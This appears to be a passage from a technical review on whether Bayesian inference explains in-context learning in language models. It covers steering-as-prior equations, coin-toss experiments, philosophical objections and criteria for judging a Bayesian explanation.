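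Here $b$ is the prior log odds, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. The steering term comes from the assumption that the network represents the concept along a single direction, so the log odds are a linear function of the activations. Adding $m\,d$ to the activations then shifts the log odds by the same amount for every input. Changing the prior has the same effect, so Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior.

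The exponent $1-\alpha$ is an empirical correction, since Bayes' rule gives $\alpha=0$ for independent examples. Earlier researchers had found that log loss falls as a power of the number of examples, so Bigelow and colleagues let each new example add less evidence than the one before, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for training steps. With $\alpha=0.5$, a hundred examples provide ten times as much evidence as one. Arora and colleagues let the evidence grow in proportion to $n$ and use $K$ to account for examples adding less evidence than Bayes' rule implies.

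Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the target becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The next table uses invented values: $b=-4.6$, which is a prior probability of 0.01, with $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$.

| Steering term $a\,m$ | Probability, no examples | Probability, 21 examples | Crossing point $N^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
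| −2.3 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 48 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 21 |
| +2.3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 5 |

Near the crossing point, a moderate change in steering raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.91. With no examples, the same change raises it only from 0.001 to 0.09. A model can therefore look stable under steering in short prompts but respond strongly in longer ones, even though the equation is continuous.

### How well the equation predicts

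Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of a thousand yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set represents a trait or outlook that the model normally avoids. Half of the answers that match the trait or outlook are "yes", so the model can't succeed by always answering "yes". The prompts had up to 128 examples, and they averaged the answers over 100 random prompts for each combination of prompt length and steering magnitude.

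They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to most of the magnitudes and predicted the answers at the rest. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 on average, and the correlation between predicted and observed crossing points was 0.97. The table gives the correlations for further models and tasks.

| Model or task | Probabilities | Crossing points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
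| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it readily adopts | 0.87 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial sentiment with exchanged labels | 0.96 | not given |

The equation has only four parameters for a grid of several hundred averages, and it could have been wrong. It requires the curves for different steering magnitudes to be parallel in log odds. If steering made a model more sensitive to evidence, for example, the curves would have different slopes.

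The test is, however, less demanding than the correlations suggest. Most of the omitted magnitudes lay between ones used for fitting, and the fit covered every prompt length, so the test is closer to interpolation than to forecasting behaviour on longer prompts. Also, because the observations run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, any curve that rises in about the right place will correlate well with them.

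The equation also holds only over a limited range, because steering stopped having a linear effect beyond a magnitude of about 3 for three of the question sets and 1.5 for the other two. Very strong steering drove the answers towards 50% even after many examples, which no change of prior would do. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the vector may have failed to capture the concept, or that this model may represent belief nonlinearly.

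### Whether steering sets a prior

In an equation that only adds terms, a prior is indistinguishable from a fixed amount of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues also applied the steering vector throughout the forward pass that read the examples, so its effect could not fade. Changing a Bayesian's prior once is enough, because each later update starts from the result of the one before.

Li and colleagues, who measured how resistant models' forecasts for coin tosses are to change, tested this by steering only at the last few positions of a record of tosses. They then added sixteen new tosses and measured how much of the difference caused by steering remained. For comparison, they measured how much of the same difference remained when real tosses had caused it.

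| Model | Steered difference remaining | Difference from real tosses remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 12% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | at most 24% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, steered at sixteen positions | 40% | 29% |

In the two smaller models, the new tosses undid most of the steering, but a neutral passage of the same length left it in place, so the loss came from the new evidence and not from distance in the text. When Li and colleagues applied the vector at every position, it acted as the constant shift that Bigelow and colleagues describe. In those models, steering therefore resembles a prior only while the vector is applied. Qwen3.8-27B kept the change after a single application, perhaps because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier text. It was the only model of this design in the comparison, so the reason is uncertain.

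Li and colleagues also tried to steer the amount of evidence instead of the forecast. They took the difference between the activations for 64 tosses and for 8, and added it to the activations for a record of 8. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the old record only as much weight as 3 to 5 new tosses, compared with 17 for a real record of 64. A steering vector can thus supply a forecast without the evidence that would make a Bayesian hold on to it. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) makes the related point that a vector can make a model perform a task without capturing the whole mechanism of in-context learning.

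### What a count of examples leaves out

Each of these formulas predicts behaviour from the number of examples alone. For a positive $K$, the prediction from Arora and colleagues' law can only rise with more examples, because each example shifts weight towards the tasks that made it more probable. But real performance sometimes falls. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions dropped from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. A Bayesian predictor can get worse when a prompt misleads it, as in the early ascent described by Lin and Lee, but this requires a richer model of the examples than one fixed probability per task.

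The order of the examples matters too. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) arranged worked solutions so that their ideas progressed smoothly, which improved performance by up to 5.42 percentage points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations. Both groups that fitted curves average over many random prompts, which hides the effect of order. So the averages may follow a smooth Bayesian curve even if the model's responses to individual prompts don't.

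A formula can forecast performance accurately without being derived from Bayes' rule. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted such a formula, which predicts performance from training compute and context length, to 12 Llama-2 models. Its average error on arithmetic problems was 0.010.

### Checking the fitted priors against something else

Bigelow and colleagues' equation is also an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$. A network's output layer turns sums into log odds, so if examples and steering each added something to the score for "yes", the same equation would follow whether or not the network represented a belief. The equation supports the Bayesian reading only if its fitted terms match quantities measured in another way.

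GINC allows one such check because its designers chose the prior, making all five concepts equally likely. The priors that Arora and colleagues recovered were noisy but roughly equal, and came closer to equal with longer examples. This is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding. If the curves for the five concepts look alike, a fit will return five similar priors, each near 0.2 because they must sum to one. A stronger test would be to train networks on concepts with unequal frequencies and try to recover those frequencies.

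Such a check isn't possible with language models. Bigelow and colleagues estimate $b$ from the behaviour they want to explain, and it largely restates how often the model gives the target answer with no examples and no steering. The evidence term is easier to check, because researchers could measure the probability a model assigns to the example answers when it has been told to adopt the trait and when it hasn't, as Imran and colleagues did for statements about authors. The log ratio of those probabilities would predict the slope of the curve before anyone had measured the curve.

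## Whether the Bayesian account explains in-context learning

A curve fitted to a model's answers can predict its further answers without explaining why it gives them. The Bayesian account as a whole may likewise predict in-context learning without explaining it. A sceptic can object that the account rules out too little, that training guarantees the agreement it predicts, or that it leaves out what most needs explaining.

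### The argument from free priors

1. On the Bayesian account, a model's predictions match the posterior predictive for some prior over latent tasks.
2. Every coherent predictor matches the posterior predictive for some prior.
3. A claim that is true of every coherent predictor tells us almost nothing about language models.
4. So the Bayesian account tells us almost nothing about language models.

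Premise 2 is true if anything can count as a latent task, because any set of next-token probabilities then matches the forecasts of some Bayesian. For example, a forecaster who commits the gambler's fallacy might give tails a probability of only 0.2 when four of the last five tosses were tails. A Bayesian who is certain that the tosses come from a machine that produces tails with the probabilities this gambler assigns would make the same forecasts.

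It stops working once the account restricts the latent tasks. We can measure how much a restriction excludes by counting the numbers that remain free in a forecaster's probabilities for ten tosses.

| What the account allows | Free numbers for ten tosses |
|---|---|
| Any latent task | 1,023 |
| One unknown bias, with any prior over biases | 10 |
| The factory's two coins, in unknown proportions | 1 |
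| The factory's two coins, in equal numbers | 0 |

Ten coin flips have 1,024 possible sequences, whose probabilities must sum to one, so 1,023 of the probabilities are free. If the latent task is the coin's bias, all sequences with the same number of heads have the same probability, so the probabilities of the eleven possible head counts determine all the others. A forecaster's predictions can therefore contradict the claim that some prior over biases produces them, even if the claim doesn't specify the prior.

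Falck and colleagues use the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to answer the objection that an unusual prior might explain a model's departure from Bayesian forecasts. Under certain regularity conditions, including that the prior spreads some probability smoothly around the truth, the posterior depends less and less on the prior as data accumulate. For example, after 7 heads in ten tosses, a uniform prior gives a forecast of 0.667 for heads, while a prior equivalent to having already seen ten more tails gives 0.364. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecasts are 0.700 and 0.693. With enough data, a large departure from one of these forecasts is also a departure from the other, and from those of every other prior that meets the conditions. The factory prior doesn't meet them, because it gives no probability to biases near 0.7.

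Falck and colleagues also tested a more lenient standard, which allows a model to discount its evidence by a constant factor. If each toss counts for half, the posterior's spread is about 1.4 times as large, but it still halves when the data quadruple. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than that.

The argument from free priors therefore works against the claim that a language model is Bayesian if that claim doesn't restrict the latent tasks. It doesn't work against the more specific claim that language models treat a list of tosses as independent draws from one source, but the martingale tests are evidence against that claim, at least for the older models that researchers tested.

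### The argument from the training loss

1. The posterior predictive under the training distribution has the lowest possible expected loss.
2. Training lowers the loss.
3. So a well-trained network's predictions approach this posterior predictive.
4. Agreement that training guarantees shows only that training worked.
5. So the agreement doesn't explain in-context learning.

The log-loss identity proves premise 1, but step 3 doesn't always follow. When trained on long lists of tasks, the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues approached ridge regression, although the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. Feder and Urbanke found that two-layer networks fell well short of the optimum when the structure of the source was hidden. A sceptic who accepts both results seems right to reply that when a network does agree with the optimum on familiar data, we learn only that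 it had enough capacity and training.

Training can't guarantee that a transformer will make Bayesian predictions on unfamiliar data, because the training loss hardly constrains its predictions there. Yet when Feder and Urbanke used the prior to calculate in advance how transformers would respond to changes such as scrambled labels, most of the results came close to the calculated values.

Premise 4 is also doubtful. We can explain where a ball comes to rest in a bowl by the bowl's shape, without tracing the ball's path. Similarly, the position of the lowest loss can explain why networks with different starting weights end up making similar predictions. This kind of explanation is useful when we can find that position without observing the networks. Researchers can do this for artificial sources by calculating the posterior predictive, but they can't do it for web text. Even perfect agreement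 with the optimum on web text wouldn't be evidence for latent tasks, because the optimum exists whether or not the text has any.

Stating the optimal inference also lets researchers learn from a model's errors. Li and colleagues, for example, had to know how much weight a Bayesian would give a summary of old tosses before they could tell that some language models gave it too little. The standard helps only if researchers set it before they see the errors, since otherwise they can choose a prior that makes each error count as a correct inference.

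The two arguments apply to different versions of the account. The objection that the account is empty applies when the prior is free to vary. Fixing the prior as the training distribution answers that objection, but the account can then be called trivial, because its predictions may simply follow from the training loss. To answer both objections, a defender has to fix the prior and make predictions that the training loss doesn't already determine.

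### The argument from what is missing

1. An explanation of in-context learning should show how a network computes its predictions, why training produces the ability, and why networks can solve tasks they weren't trained on.
2. The formula for the posterior predictive shows none of these.
3. So the Bayesian account doesn't explain in-context learning.

The usual reply to premise 1 comes from the vision neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, a cash register computes sums because a customer's bill should be the same whatever the order of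 the items. We can know this without knowing whether the register stores numbers in decimal or binary, or runs on gears or circuits.

For example, a large transformer that Akyürek and colleagues trained on noisy regression data matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty. The computational explanation is that this penalty gives the lowest expected error. That explanation holds whether the network reaches the estimate by gradient descent or by Bayesian updating.

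Other behaviour depends on the algorithm the network uses. Kang and colleagues found that error rose sharply when networks without normalized attention weights received more examples than in training. The posterior predictive can't account for this rise, but an iterative method with steps that are too large can. So a computational explanation is a real explanation, but it covers only behaviour that doesn't depend on how the network does the calculation.

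The optimum also can't explain how networks change during training, because it stays the same throughout. The networks that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains spent a long time on a plateau before they switched to counting successors. Wurgaft and colleagues group earlier research by whether it describes what strategies networks follow, when they follow them or how they carry them out, and ask why networks learn these strategies at all. They report that their formula succeeds only when it includes both added assumptions, a preference for simple predictors and diminishing returns from training.

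They also found that the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially as they widened part of the network. This makes sense if wider networks can store a long list of tasks more easily. But they estimated the penalty separately for each width, so the decline still needs explaining. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues (2025) reached a similar formula from different assumptions, using a measure of complexity that depends on the architecture. Such a measure might eventually let researchers predict the penalty instead of fitting it.

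Feder and Urbanke propose something similar. A network with random weights already makes some predictors more likely than others, so they treat the architecture as a prior over predictors. The more complex the posterior predictive is under that prior, the more training sequences a network needs to reach it. This could explain why hidden structure took more training to learn. However, they use the measured gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor as an indication of how much training is needed, and don't calculate that amount beforehand.

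The hierarchical account of Wurgaft and colleagues can explain success on new tasks, which a prior restricted to the training tasks can't, but it needs a list of candidate predictors. For mixtures of Markov chains, other researchers have identified four. Two recall the training chains and two infer new ones, and in each pair one uses single-token frequencies and the other uses transitions. Wurgaft and colleagues expect they could extend their account to include these four. Each added candidate would make the results easier to fit, so the extended account would need stricter tests.

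The argument shows that the posterior predictive alone is an incomplete explanation of in-context learning, but not that it explains nothing, because premise 1 requires a single theory to answer several separate questions.

### The same dispute about human minds

Psychologists had this argument a decade before in-context learning became a topic. Since the 1990s, many had modelled perception, reasoning and language learning as Bayesian inference. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, compared the most ambitious of this work to behaviourism, which also set aside what happens inside the head. They called Bayesian inference "conceptually trivial" and argued that the substantive assumptions are often in the choice of hypotheses and approximations. They wanted researchers to develop Bayesian models together with theories of mechanism.

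Bowers and Davis (2012) called many Bayesian models "just-so stories". They argued that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors until a model fits the data, and that simpler non-Bayesian models usually fit just as well. They also pointed out that proofs that neurons could compute in a Bayesian way are not evidence that they do. Similarly, constructions that show how attention could carry out Bayesian averaging are not evidence that trained transformers do this.

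The Bayesians mostly replied that the critics had misdescribed them. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues told Jones and Love that Bayesian researchers already cared about algorithms and neural circuits, paid close attention to the structure of the environment, and compared rival models. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) argued that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood the aims of Bayesian modelling and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives.

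Some of the criticisms are weaker for small networks because an experimenter can choose everything the network learns from, such as flips of coins whose bias is always 0.2 or 0.8. Psychologists can't control a child's experience this completely.

| Criticism by Jones and Love | Small networks trained on a chosen prior | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the environment that the model assumes | Answered, since the experimenter created it | Still applies, since the task distribution of web text is unknown |
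| The models ignore evidence about internal processes | Partly answered by probes and by removing parts of networks | Mostly still applies |
| Researchers rarely compare several Bayesian models | Answered, for example by comparing memorizing and generalizing predictors | Partly answered by competing scaling laws |
| Bayesian models restate existing mechanistic theories | Sometimes applies, as when gradient descent gives the ridge estimate | Hard to judge without an agreed mechanism |

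Some of the Bayesians in that dispute later turned to neural networks. Noah Goodman, who co-wrote the reply to Jones and Love, also co-wrote the paper by Wurgaft and colleagues and the one by Arora and colleagues on scaling laws. In 2018, Thomas Griffiths and four co-authors recast a gradient-based meta-learning method as hierarchical Bayesian inference. Zhu and Griffiths later explained GPT-4's incoherent probabilities by a prior centred on one half. Bowers and Davis's objection applied here too, because random noise explained the pattern equally well.

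Another project involving Griffiths is harder to call a just-so story. McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do better on a task when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has only one right answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% of the time when it was improbable. A decoder should consider how common a sentence is only if it is uncertain about the cipher. Suppose a network's reading of the cipher favours the right sentence over a similar wrong one by 20 to 1. The posterior odds are also 20 to 1 if the two sentences are equally common, but they become 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence if it is 100 times as common. McCoy and colleagues could predict the direction of the effect from the training task, but not its size, because nobody had measured GPT-4's uncertainty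 about the cipher.

### Explanations from the training text

Other researchers look for the origin of in-context learning in specific features of the training data. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of labeled images and varied how the sequences were made. Transformers learned to use the labels in the prompt when items appeared in bursts, when there were many rare classes, and when the same item could have different labels in different sequences.

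The posterior predictive accounts for part of this. If an image has the same label in every training sequence, a network that has memorized the label gains nothing from seeing it in the prompt. If the labels change between sequences, only the prompt can reveal them. The posterior predictive doesn't explain why rarity matters, because an exact Bayesian with a fixed list of labels would know the rare ones as well as the common ones. A network with limited capacity and training may not memorize the rare ones. Chan and colleagues also found that recurrent networks didn't acquire the ability from the same data. The optimum doesn't depend on the architecture, so neither it nor the data alone can explain that difference.

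Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for *parallel structures* in the training text of language models. These are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. They identified a pair by checking whether training on one phrase made the other easier to predict. Removing these structures from the training text lowered in-context accuracy by 51%, while removing random text lowered it by 2%. This is some of the most direct evidence about where in-context learning comes from in language models, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and measured the effect.

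The finding is compatible with the Bayesian account. Two phrases that share a template are evidence of a shared latent task. If no document in a corpus ever repeated a task, earlier examples would provide little information about later ones, and the best predictor for that corpus would largely ignore demonstrations. But parallel structure explains why a network uses the examples in its prompt at all, not how far they move its forecast, which the prior explains. Suppose one corpus contains toss records from the factory's coins and another contains records from coins with uniformly distributed biases. Both are full of parallel structures in an identical format, so parallel structure alone implies that networks trained on either will use earlier tosses. The Bayesian account also implies that, after seven heads in ten tosses, the network trained on the factory's coins will forecast heads with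 a probability of 0.798 and the other with 0.667.

For language models, only the parallel-structure explanation is supported by evidence from changing the training text. To test what the Bayesian account adds, researchers could vary how common each task is in a corpus while keeping the number and format of repeated tasks fixed, then check whether the model's predictions after one or two demonstrations shift by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

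### Criteria for an explanation

These arguments suggest four things to check before accepting a Bayesian fit as an explanation. Researchers should have fixed the prior and any other adjustable parameters before they saw the outputs, or measured them separately. A plausible rival account should have predicted something different. Changing the supposed cause should change the behaviour as predicted. The Bayesian account should also imply where the fit will fail.

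The table applies these criteria to Feder and Urbanke's experiments on small transformers and to the curves that Arora and colleagues fitted to instruction-tuned language models.

| Criterion | Feder and Urbanke | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities fixed in advance | Yes, the researchers chose the prior before training | No, they estimated the priors and the learning efficiency from the same curves |
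| A rival predicted something different | Yes, a predictor based on token counts did 0.211 bits worse in an unseen context | Hardly, since an ordinary logistic curve had about the same average error |
| Changing the cause has the predicted effect | Yes, a different prior on coins changed the total loss by 2.293 bits, and the Bayesian figure was 2.290 | Unclear, because instruction tuning changed other fitted quantities as well as the prior |
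| The account implies where the match breaks down | Yes, when the same limited set of tasks repeats in training | No, and the fits leave out the end of the context window, where many models got worse |

Feder and Urbanke provide further evidence from changing the training distribution. They trained a transformer on shuffled tokens, and its loss stayed within 0.0043 bits of the loss of a Bayesian predictor that uses only token frequencies, at each of the sixteen tokens compared. The change therefore produced the predictor that the Bayesian account requires.

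The criteria apply to individual results, so an experiment can meet them in one test and not in another. When Feder and Urbanke replaced two transition tables instead of one, the extra loss was, at all 14 times they checked, consistent with the doubling they had derived. This result meets the first criterion but not the second, since predictors that aren't Bayesian can show the same doubling.
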